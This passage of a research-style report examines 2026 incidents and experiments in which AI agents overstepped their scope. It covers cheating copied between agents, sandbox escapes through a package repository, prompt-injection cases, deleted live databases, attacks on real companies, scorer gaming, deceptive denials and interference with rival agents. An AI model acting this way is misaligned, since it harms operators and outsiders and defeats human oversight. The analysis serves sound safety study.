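| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
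| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents in teams also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given the sentence.

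A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating was permitted or by showing how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid gave agents the same cheat and changed only what was recorded about it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Approval evidently mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat when it was recorded as no longer acceptable, so seeing a working method probably mattered a great deal too.

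Cheating could carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on 70% of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the network was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

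Honest agents could slow the cheating by warning against it. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when they gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was marked this way, compared with 20% when it was unmarked.

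Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never cheated. However, Vaid cites a separate study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's resistance to copying cheats may depend heavily on the setting.

These results make it more likely that the message board changed what agents did, rather than just gathering agents that would have attacked anyway. They can't show how large the effect was, because cheating on a faulty programming test is a far smaller step than breaking into a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

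Cheating spread in a similar way among agents doing mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a test in which one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved statement trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking there for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

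In that case, the library distributed the cheat because the checker had approved it. Vaid's experiments suggest that a better checker would help, but that rejected cheats should also be hidden from other agents. OpenAI had in effect done this when it wiped the first message board on 6 July, but the agents could still write to a shared repository, and they started again there.

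## What tools, permissions and running time change

OpenAI meant its agents to be offline, but they did far more damage than AISI's agents, which had open internet access. The permissions operators grant are evidently a poor guide to what an agent can reach or what it will do there.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had found a test in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. The exercise's invented company happened to share its name with a real website, and the models hacked into that site, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In another incident, an agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, a programming tool with millions of users, shared credentials with the system that publishes Cline's software. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, reports that a prompt injection against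 this agent led to an unauthorised release.

| Case | Tools granted | Route to unintended access | Initiative | Safeguards switched off | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's broken exercise | Command line | Wrongly set boundary | Unrequested means | None reported | None |
| Replit | Database commands | Overly wide permissions | Unrequested means | None reported | Live database deleted, later restored |
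| PocketOS | Command line, files | Overly wide permissions, borrowed token | Unrequested means | None reported | Live database lost for up to three days |
| Meta | Posting on a forum | Wrong advice that a person followed | Unrequested means | None reported | Data exposed to staff for almost two hours |
| EchoLeak | Search of email and documents | Planted text, granted permissions | Ordinary steps | None | None in real attacks |
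| Comet | Browser with the user's logins | Planted text, granted permissions | Ordinary steps | None | None (demonstration) |
| Cline | Bug reports, shared credentials | Planted text, overly wide permissions | Ordinary steps | None reported | Unauthorised software release |
| ROME training run | Command line | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Processors used for mining |
| Mythos Preview's escape | Sandbox with a few network services | Broken boundary, on request | Unrequested public posts | None reported | Escape method published |
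| Claude in "offline" tests | Command line, internet by mistake | Wrongly set boundary, then broken ones | Unrequested means | Cyber classifiers | Data taken, an account deleted |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Internet by mistake | Wrongly set boundary, then a broken one | Unrequested means | None reported | Real website broken into |
| AISI's tests | Command line, open internet | Overly wide permissions | Unrequested means | Cyber classifiers | None found |
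| Hugging Face | Command line, package installation | Broken boundaries | Unrequested means | Cyber classifiers and other product safeguards | Credentials, code and internal data taken |

Most of these agents did their assigned work by a method nobody had requested. The exceptions are mainly the prompt injections, in which an outsider supplied part of the task.

The cases differ more in their safeguards. Testers had switched off the cyber classifiers in several of the attacks on outside organisations, but there is no sign that anyone had switched off safeguards at Replit, PocketOS or Meta. A filter for hacking would probably have missed those cases, since a valid command to delete a database doesn't look like an attack.

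Agents with more tools don't always do more harm. Meta's agent needed only the ability to post on a forum to cause harm. AISI's agents had far more tools and did no known harm, in large part because a maintainer was careful.

The table can't show how much any tool raises the risk, because it leaves out all the agents that had the same tools and did nothing unusual.

### Access as a graph

An agent's access is easier to understand as a *graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system the agent might use, such as a sandbox, a server or an account. An arrow runs from one system to another if an agent with access to the first can use it to get into the second. The agent's real reach includes the systems its operators gave it access to and every system it can get to from those by following the arrows.

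Suppose that an agent may install software packages and do nothing else outside its sandbox. The graph has four points in a row:

sandbox → package server → internet → another company's server

| Line | Intended use | What the agent needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to package server | Installing software | Its ordinary permission |
| Package server to internet | Fetching packages from public collections | A flaw that makes the server fetch other things |
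| Internet to the company's server | Access for the company's own staff | A working login |

An agent that can only install packages reaches the first two points. With the same single permission from its operators, an agent that can find and exploit the flaw also reaches the internet, and it may reach all four points if somebody has left a login in a public file.

A more capable model can generally use every route between systems that a weaker one can, and some that the weaker one can't. Replacing the model can therefore increase what it can access, even if the operators change nothing else. The increase can be sudden, because one new route gives the model access to everything that can be reached through it.

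The example is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then went through the package repository, which had its own connection.

Agents can also gain access through each other. Before the attack, OpenAI had removed the shared repository credential from new research work, but this did not prevent another message board. METR found that agents could write to the July board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. When one agent posted a login there, all the others on the board could try it.

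Disconnecting the package server from the internet would have confined the agents in the example to two points, however good they were at using stolen logins. An operator could load the server with packages in advance and then disconnect it, but agents would lack any package that nobody had anticipated. OpenAI eventually removed the repository from its research environment.

Nobody has the complete graph of connections. Operators know which ones they built, but they may not know about others created by flaws, such as the previously unknown ones in OpenAI's repository. Add-ons can also add more connections. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, went beyond what the user's task required, often by both collecting extra data and performing extra operations.

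A graph also doesn't show the harm an agent can do with access it is supposed to have. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for a shared slot that each needed to resolve its own. When a monitor blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident, the other agent needlessly missed its deadline in at most 1 run in 40, down from about 15. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which the monitor allowed because the agent was permitted to edit that incident.

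### Longer runs

An agent that can reach a system may never touch it, but a longer run gives it more occasions to do so. As with ignored instructions, if each step carries an independent chance *p* of overstepping, the chance of at least one overstep in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.0001, or one step in 10,000, the chance of at least one such step is about 10% over 1,000 steps, 13% over 1,400 and 63% over 10,000. Claude Mythos 5 took roughly 1,400 steps before it published its malicious package.

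Short tests can easily miss a rate this low. A tester who ran 100 agents for 50 steps each would have about a 61% chance of seeing no overstep. The tester might then approve the model for runs of 10,000 steps, most of which would include at least one overstep.

In practice, however, steps depend on one another, and the chance varies from step to step. For instance, OpenAI found that its agents' misconduct could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. Some of these agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

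Differences between tasks can make the formula overestimate how many runs include an overstep. Suppose one task in 100 is impossible, agents given it overstep on 1% of their steps, and agents on other tasks never do. If all runs are equally long, the average rate is still 0.0001 per step. But only about 1% of 1,000-step runs would include an overstep, compared with the 10% that the formula gives. Making the runs ten times as long would hardly change this, because almost every agent with the impossible task would already have overstepped.

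If the chance of an overstep at each step rises during a run, the formula can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the chance starts at 0.0001 and doubles after every 1,000 steps, as the agent runs out of legitimate ideas. Over 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one overstep is more than 95%. An operator who measured the rate over the first 1,000 steps and assumed it stayed constant would estimate 39%.

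OpenAI's finding is compatible with both patterns, which need different remedies. If a few impossible tasks cause most of the trouble, operators should find and remove them. If agents become more reckless as they go on, limiting their running time would help even when the task is sound. In the second example, stopping the agent at 3,000 steps would lower the chance to about 50%, but it would also cut off any work that needed longer.

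An agent's recent actions also affect the risk. Mythos 5 became much less likely to obey a reminder about scope after a few turns of its own activity, so one overstep may make another more likely.

Agents can also influence one another, as they did on OpenAI's message board. If agents overstep independently, the number that do so in a large batch stays fairly close to the average. But if they copy one another, many batches may pass without trouble before hundreds overstep together, so a record of trouble-free batches is much weaker evidence of safety.

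### The same model in different surroundings

The incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of tools or instructions. Experiments can isolate it by using the same model and changing its setup.

OpenAI ran a preliminary experiment of this kind after the July attack. It compared the lightweight, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models with a product's scaffold and system prompt. (A *system prompt* is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.) Changing the setup could reduce a model's rate of compromising infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One passage of OpenAI's report identifies the product as ChatGPT, and another identifies it as Codex, the company's coding agent, whose system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds.

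A hundredfold drop is very large, but OpenAI published neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. If half the agents had originally attacked something out of scope, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 200 doing so, or 100 agents in a batch of 20,000. The prompt and the scaffold (the program around the model) also changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

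*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder kind of misconduct in much more detail. The researchers gave coding agents 500 harmless chores and checked whether the agents changed files, or read sensitive ones, without the user's authorisation. In one chore, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of live passwords, and it deleted everything.

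The table shows how often three models overstepped in four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Of the three models, it overstepped most often in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI, so the ranking of models also depended on the harness. OpenHands' caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since its agents completed 75% of the chores, compared with 70% in Claude Code. The comparison slightly favors OpenHands because the team left out its runs that timed out.

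These rates don't describe Claude Code with its default settings, because the team tested the agents with their permission checks disabled. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. When people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, they rejected about a quarter of the oversteps it had flagged.

Qu and colleagues also wrote 76 tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, and ran both in Claude Code. Removing the statement of consent raised GLM-4.6's rate from 0% to 17.1% and Sonnet 4.6's from 3.9% to 15.8%. However, the team had picked these tasks by hand. In the full benchmark, where the tasks also varied in several other ways, the effect on GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Spelling out what the user consents to seems to help a lot in some tasks but very little in most.

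This is a problem for testers as well as users, because a test that spells out the scope measures whether an agent can follow stated limits, which users seldom provide. Explicit limits can also fail. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra still went out of scope in 2 of 500 simulated runs after testers made the rules more explicit.

The harness also affects how often deliberate attacks succeed. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that changing the harness could raise the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one harness, and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others.

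### Having a tool and noticing it

None of these experiments tested the models without tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap.

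Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With it, the model attempted or made a prohibited transfer in 63% of ordinary requests and in 85% of those that described the payment ambiguously, such as an "internal correction". In one example, it refused in words to send $2,000, then sent two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool.

That contrast is partly true by definition, because a model with no tool can't make a prohibited transfer. Results also varied between models. Mistral 7B made no prohibited transfers in ordinary requests, even with the tool, although it sometimes recommended breaking the rules when it had no tool.

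Kanchi's main experiment avoids the problem of definition because every agent had the same tools and permissions throughout. Two agents prepared separate software releases on shared machines. Each could technically cancel the other's work, but its written assignment covered only its own release. Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, whether the list stated what the agent would gain by interfering, and whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

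| Interference listed? | Gain stated? | Competitive reward? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tool for interfering was always available, but no agent interfered unless the list suggested it, so permission alone was not enough in this setting. Sonnet 4.5 interfered every time when the agents were competing and the list named the action and its payoff.

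The experiment is evidence that a scaffold can provoke misconduct by the way it presents an agent's options, which operators may not think of as a safety decision. It does not establish that agents overstep only when the option is listed for them. OpenAI's agents, which were far more capable and ran for much longer, found a way through the package repository without any such list. GLM-5 also returned no text in about a third of its calls in some of the conditions without a list, so a few of its zeros may reflect missing responses.

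Some changes to a scaffold make little difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored six models more than 60,000 times on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, directly and in three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because it broke up questions and lost the answer options.

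These tests measured what models write, and Gringras didn't vary the models' permissions. The small average effect is therefore compatible with the large effects in coding agents. The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the flattery test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Whether tools create the risk or expose it

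Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is "a primary driver of safety misalignment". A sceptic could reply that the models already had a tendency towards unsafe behaviour and the tools only let them act on it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about models that share the same tools.

Models with the same tools often behave differently, which suggests that the tools are not mainly responsible. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when both had the same open internet access. In another of Kanchi's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs, while older models interfered about nine times in ten under the same conditions. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own research code, with opportunities to pursue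 other goals. The models didn't scheme unless a prompt encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal.

Changing a model's surroundings can greatly change its behavior even when its tools stay the same, which suggests that tools don't merely expose a fixed tendency. Kanchi's lists changed Sonnet 4.5's rate from 0% to 100%, and a notice prohibiting access stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every replay of its attack on a real company.

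Even the ranking of two models can change with the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But in AISI's simulated scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than Sol. The tests measured different actions, and Astra often recognised AISI's as artificial, so the results don't contradict each other, but a single score for "tendency to overstep" would rank the models wrongly on one of the tests.

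A more accurate account separates two quantities. The chance that an agent reaches something it shouldn't is

*P*(it has a usable route) × *P*(it takes the route, if it has one)

Tools, permissions and the model's skill determine which routes to unintended access an agent can use. Training, instructions and the immediate situation largely determine whether it tries them. AISI's open internet connection gave every agent many of the same routes, so most of the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol probably came from whether they tried them. A low overall rate of unintended access can result from few usable routes or few attempts. GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's scenarios mostly reflected its prediction that an attack would fail.

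Tools add risk by expanding what an AI agent can do, but they don't fully explain how likely it is to cause harm. Operators have firmer control over what the agent can do, since an enforced limit works however the model behaves. They can estimate the likelihood of harm only by testing, and test conditions may differ from those in which the agent will work.

The newer Claude models' refusals in Kanchi's experiment suggest that training can make models less likely to interfere with another agent's work. But those models mostly explained their refusals by citing the harm to the other agent, and less often by saying that the other release was outside their assignment. A model that declines because of the harm might still overstep when it foresees none. By its own account, the PocketOS agent made this kind of mistake when it deleted a live database that it took for test data.

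## Whether these systems have initiative of their own

Investigators often write that an agent "wanted" a flag or "believed" it was in a simulation. Some philosophers and AI researchers consider such language accurate, some consider it a useful fiction, and some think it has misled people who study AI misconduct. These views lead to different predictions about what an agent will do when its circumstances change, so the 2026 investigations can partly test them. The incidents are good evidence that agents choose methods nobody asked for, but they provide no clear evidence that any agent had a goal of its own.

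### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines a person playing chess against a computer. The player could in principle predict the computer's moves from its circuits or its program, but both methods are far too slow. The player does better to assume that the computer is trying to win and ask which move would be most rational, given what it has registered about the board. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. The prediction is the same whether the player calls the computer's states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

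Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really does have beliefs. That seems too broad, since even a lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit, so we learned nothing new from the method.

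Some explanations of the incidents add as little as saying that a lectern stays put because it wants to. One is that Alibaba's agent mined cryptocurrency because it wanted money. This explanation fits a desire to an action that was already known, and the published account doesn't use that desire to predict anything else. Claude Mythos 5 is a better test case because Anthropic edited its transcript and observed what the model did next. The table compares three interpretations of the model with those results.

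| Interpretation of Mythos 5 | More realistic evidence | A plain statement that the host is on the public internet |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted the flag, avoided real harm and believed the internet was simulated | Fewer attacks | No attack |
| It knew the internet was real and didn't care about harm | No change | No change |
| It wanted the flag and held back only when almost certain of real harm | Little change | No attack |
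| *What happened* | *No change* | *It never used its original route* |

Dennett's standard supports adopting the third interpretation. But it is the only one that someone could have written to fit both results, so it needs a test on a new case before it deserves much confidence.

Dennett also has a rule for ascribing beliefs, which is to assume that a system believes the truths that matter to its aims and that its experience has made available. For example, we are rightly suspicious of someone who says they didn't know a gun was loaded after watching it being loaded. Mythos 5 had received hundreds of realistic outputs, so the rule favours saying that it knew. But Dennett accepts that the method gives no stable answer about people who seem to deceive themselves, and he thinks that in those cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

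That may be the best description of Mythos 5, whose answers changed with the wording of the question. Dennett also points out that people have to state beliefs more precisely than they hold them when they put them into words, as when a waiter asks a customer how many baked beans they would like. The odds that Mythos 5 gave for its target being real may not correspond to anything that guided its actions.

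### Models as role-players

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) are much more reluctant to ascribe beliefs. A language model continues a text in ways its training makes likely. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the model produces what such a character would probably say, and if the conversation drifts, the character can drift too. They compare this to improvised theatre because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance.

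In one example, a model plays twenty questions and is supposed to think of an object. After the last question, the user asks what the object was, then regenerates the answer. The model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it had never picked one.

Regenerating answers can also help tell kinds of falsehood apart. A model that is making things up should give widely different answers each time. A model playing an honest but misinformed character should give much the same answer each time. A model playing a deceiver may be consistent within one conversation, but its story should change depending on what the listener already knows.

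Anthropic's replays come fairly close to this test. The research prototype usually repeated its mistake about the simulation, which looks more like an honest error than a fabrication. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when told operators would not see its answer. This slightly resembles the deceiver's pattern, but a model's answers can change with the wording of a question for many other reasons. A closer test would have the model answer the same question for listeners who know different facts.

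The prototype's decision to stop better illustrates the twenty-questions point. Its transcript reads like a story about someone who discovers a mistake and does the right thing. But given the same text, the model usually produced a character that continued. A single transcript is therefore a poor guide to what a model tends to do, even when it seems to reveal the model's character.

Agents that said they believed they were in a simulation may have been role-playing. The prompts set up a hacking competition, and a contestant might well treat everything nearby as part of the game. The Hugging Face attackers are harder to explain this way, since some of them wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. Those agents hadn't simply misunderstood. A role-play theorist could say that they were playing characters who break rules, but a theory that allows any character after the fact can't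 predict what an agent will do.

Shanahan and colleagues name one character in advance, the AI of science fiction that turns on humans to ensure its own survival. The agents on OpenAI's message board did not fit that character well, because some volunteered for experiments that could crash or end their own runs, and they were trying to fool a scorer.

Role-play may also describe these agents less well than it describes the systems Shanahan and colleagues had in mind. They were writing mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and said it was unclear how further training would affect their account. The agents in the 2026 incidents had received extensive further training that rewarded them for completing tasks. That training is at least as plausible a source of their persistence as any character in fiction.

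### Agents as systems that adapt

For Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

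0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, 0.30. Now suppose that somebody swaps the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that learns of this and starts going left was evidently going right *because of* the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe passes no such test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Awkwardly, the definition counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but in general not the finished model, because the model's policy no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Only the designers could respond, by building a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

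Taken literally, this would mean that no model in the incidents was an agent by itself. But the verdict probably doesn't carry over to language models. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell a person that an action now has different consequences. One can also tell a language model, which may then act differently without any change to its weights. A strict reader could reply that this is still one fixed policy responding to different inputs, and the definition doesn't clearly settle the matter.

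Resampling comes close to the experiment that the definition suggests. Most of Anthropic's edits changed the evidence about the model's surroundings. The closest match is the edit that let the research prototype end a broken task without penalty, because it changed the result of one of the prototype's available actions. With that edit, the prototype gave up in every replay. Its search for other routes to the flag evidently depended on the consequences of stopping, much as the mouse's choice depended on the cheese.

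With enough experiments of this kind, researchers might rely less on the chain of thought as evidence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, researchers can recover an approximate map of cause and effect using only how an agent's decisions change under different interventions. In its example, the researchers can't observe a patient's diseases but can work out how they are related by watching a doctor adapt the treatment. In principle, the same approach could reveal which features of the internet mattered to Mythos 5's actions, regardless of what it wrote about them, but Anthropic's few edits are only a start.

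### Agency as a matter of degree

The approaches so far try to say what makes something an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, think agency comes in degrees and list four characteristics that increase it:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
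- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if somebody had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Systems have changed a lot on this scale since 2023. GPT-4 chose what to write to the TaskRabbit worker, but a researcher did all the typing and clicking, so its impact was largely indirect. Mythos 5 worked out for itself how to get a package onto PyPI and kept to one plan for about 1,400 actions, without a person carrying them out.

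A high position on the scale is a poor guide to obedience, though. The models that solved the Zero Energy range planned for hours and acted on their own, and they did exactly what the testers had asked. Users also want underspecification, since an agent that needed instructions for every step would save them very little work. The scale measures how much an agent could get done before anyone had a chance to object, which is different from how much harm it could do, as the forum post at Meta showed.

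Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that calling a system agentic doesn't move responsibility away from people. They compare developers and companies to employers, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. OpenAI's experience supports both points. Nobody there had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff had chosen the tasks, the training and the monitoring.

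### What the ape-language research got wrong

The strongest sceptical case comes from researchers at AISI, whose own agents targeted strangers a year later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

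Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theory and language that assumes the systems have minds. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme. They accept that agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody specified, such as downloading a software library, so they don't dispute that these systems have initiative in the weakest sense.

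GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker is one of their anecdotes. They are right that retellings left out the researcher's part, though ARC Evals' own record resolves their complaint that nobody could check the prompts. The 2026 evidence is harder to dismiss as anecdotes. AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs and reported how many went out of scope. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few of those runs can have had the same accidental internet connection, so the search is a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen, but it is good evidence that Anthropic did not pick only striking examples.

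The studies vary in how well they were controlled. Summerfield and colleagues object that some studies told a model to do something and then reported with alarm that it had done so. They also note that a study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when the model might have just played badly. Anthropic's replays were much better controlled. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to some additions but not others, so the content of the added text mattered, not just its presence. The Hugging Face investigation had no such comparison.

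Summerfield and colleagues also object to invented scenarios. They write that a model wavering between two instructions about shutting itself down sounds sinister, but that nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between two desserts. They compare models to actors, whose willingness to play a gangster is no evidence of how they behave off stage. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after writing that the company was real. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job with a password that didn't work, and no fictional scenario was involved.

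The critics also argue that the distinction between obeying and scheming matters because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do." AISI's replays tested this fairly directly. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit order not to attack but ignored a statement that the developers were out of scope, so it was neither fully compliant nor indifferent to instructions.

Theory and language remain the weakest points. Summerfield and colleagues say that an agent deceives only if it misleads somebody while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. AISI's agent arguably met that standard when it denied that its own fix contained malware and invented a second person to agree. Mythos 5's claims about simulation don't clearly meet it, because nobody has established what the accurate private picture was. Yet words such as "believed", "excited" and "altruistic" appear throughout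 accounts of the 2026 incidents, including careful ones. Dennett would allow such words where they help to predict what an agent does next. By his test, "believed the scorer would read its transcript" is justified because it explains why agents that already had their flags kept working, while "excited" seems to add much less.

### Unrequested means and independent ends

An agent might break into a server because access helps with its task, or because access to servers is itself one of its goals. The break-in looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suggest telling them apart by changing the situation so that access to the server no longer helps with the task. The agent should then stop trying to break in if it was doing so only for the task, and continue if access was itself a goal.

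Something like this happened during the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, the agent that assigned much of the board's work hoped that Hugging Face's systems also ran the ExploitGym targets, because agents could then have swapped in easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to abandon the attack. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

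Another agent had proposed the programs that would report on the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. It built one for its own run, then deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that a trick it was planning had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task. An agent that mainly wanted to gather knowledge or extend its control would have had little reason to give up so easily.

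The agents that risked their runs for others are the most likely to have had a goal of their own. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that setting up a reporting program would be altruistic. But a trained habit of cooperation explains this behavior about as well as a new goal does.

The agents may have wanted the score itself. OpenAI wanted working attacks that used the specified flaws, while agents with impossible tasks tried to make the scorer pass them anyway. In one sense, that goal already differed from their operators'. But it was much narrower than seeking money or survival, because it came from the assignment and would presumably end with it.

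Anthropic reports no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba is the one case that remains unexplained, and it also has the least published evidence. None of this rules out that current models have goals of their own. Investigators mostly saw agents that were still working on a task, so there is little evidence of what an agent would do without one.

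What counts as an end also depends on what the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues warn that if someone modelling a situation leaves out the real goal, their method will label the steps leading to it as the goal. Similarly, retellings of Mythos Preview's escape that left out the instruction behind it made breaking out look like an end in itself.

### Risk without consciousness

When a system uses means that nobody requested, the harm is the same whichever account is right. Chan and colleagues explicitly set consciousness aside, and Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies his method to any system whose behavior the method can predict, "whatever its innards". Even Shanahan and colleagues, who think there is "no-one at home" in a chatbot, warn that a role-playing agent with email or a bank account can do real damage. Someone who has sent it money is no better off if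 it was only playing a part. Hugging Face likewise had to replace its stolen credentials whether or not the agents that took them wanted anything in Dennett's sense.

The accounts suggest different precautions. If a model is playing a part, operators might give it the role of a consultant bound by a client's contract instead of a contestant who must never give up. If its behaviour depends on the consequences of its actions, they should keep the penalty for quitting a task low and stop rewarding shortcuts. Permissions enforced by a separate program work in either case, so an operator can limit what an agent can reach without first deciding which account is right.

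An agent with its own goals beyond the task might behave well in tests to gain more access later, so passing would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave once it had that access. An agent that oversteps only to finish its work is easier to catch, because testers can give it a task with no legitimate solution and see what it does. Anthropic has now added such a task to its pre-release model tests.

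## How often it happens and how large the present risk is

Nobody has published a reliable measure of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The available counts come mostly from developers and testers searching their own records, and imply rates ranging from one run in five to one in tens of millions. People who accept all these figures still disagree about the present risk, largely because they make different assumptions about agents that nobody has checked.

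### Two searches of Anthropic's records

In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the three incidents it disclosed that month. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, because one incident covered four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

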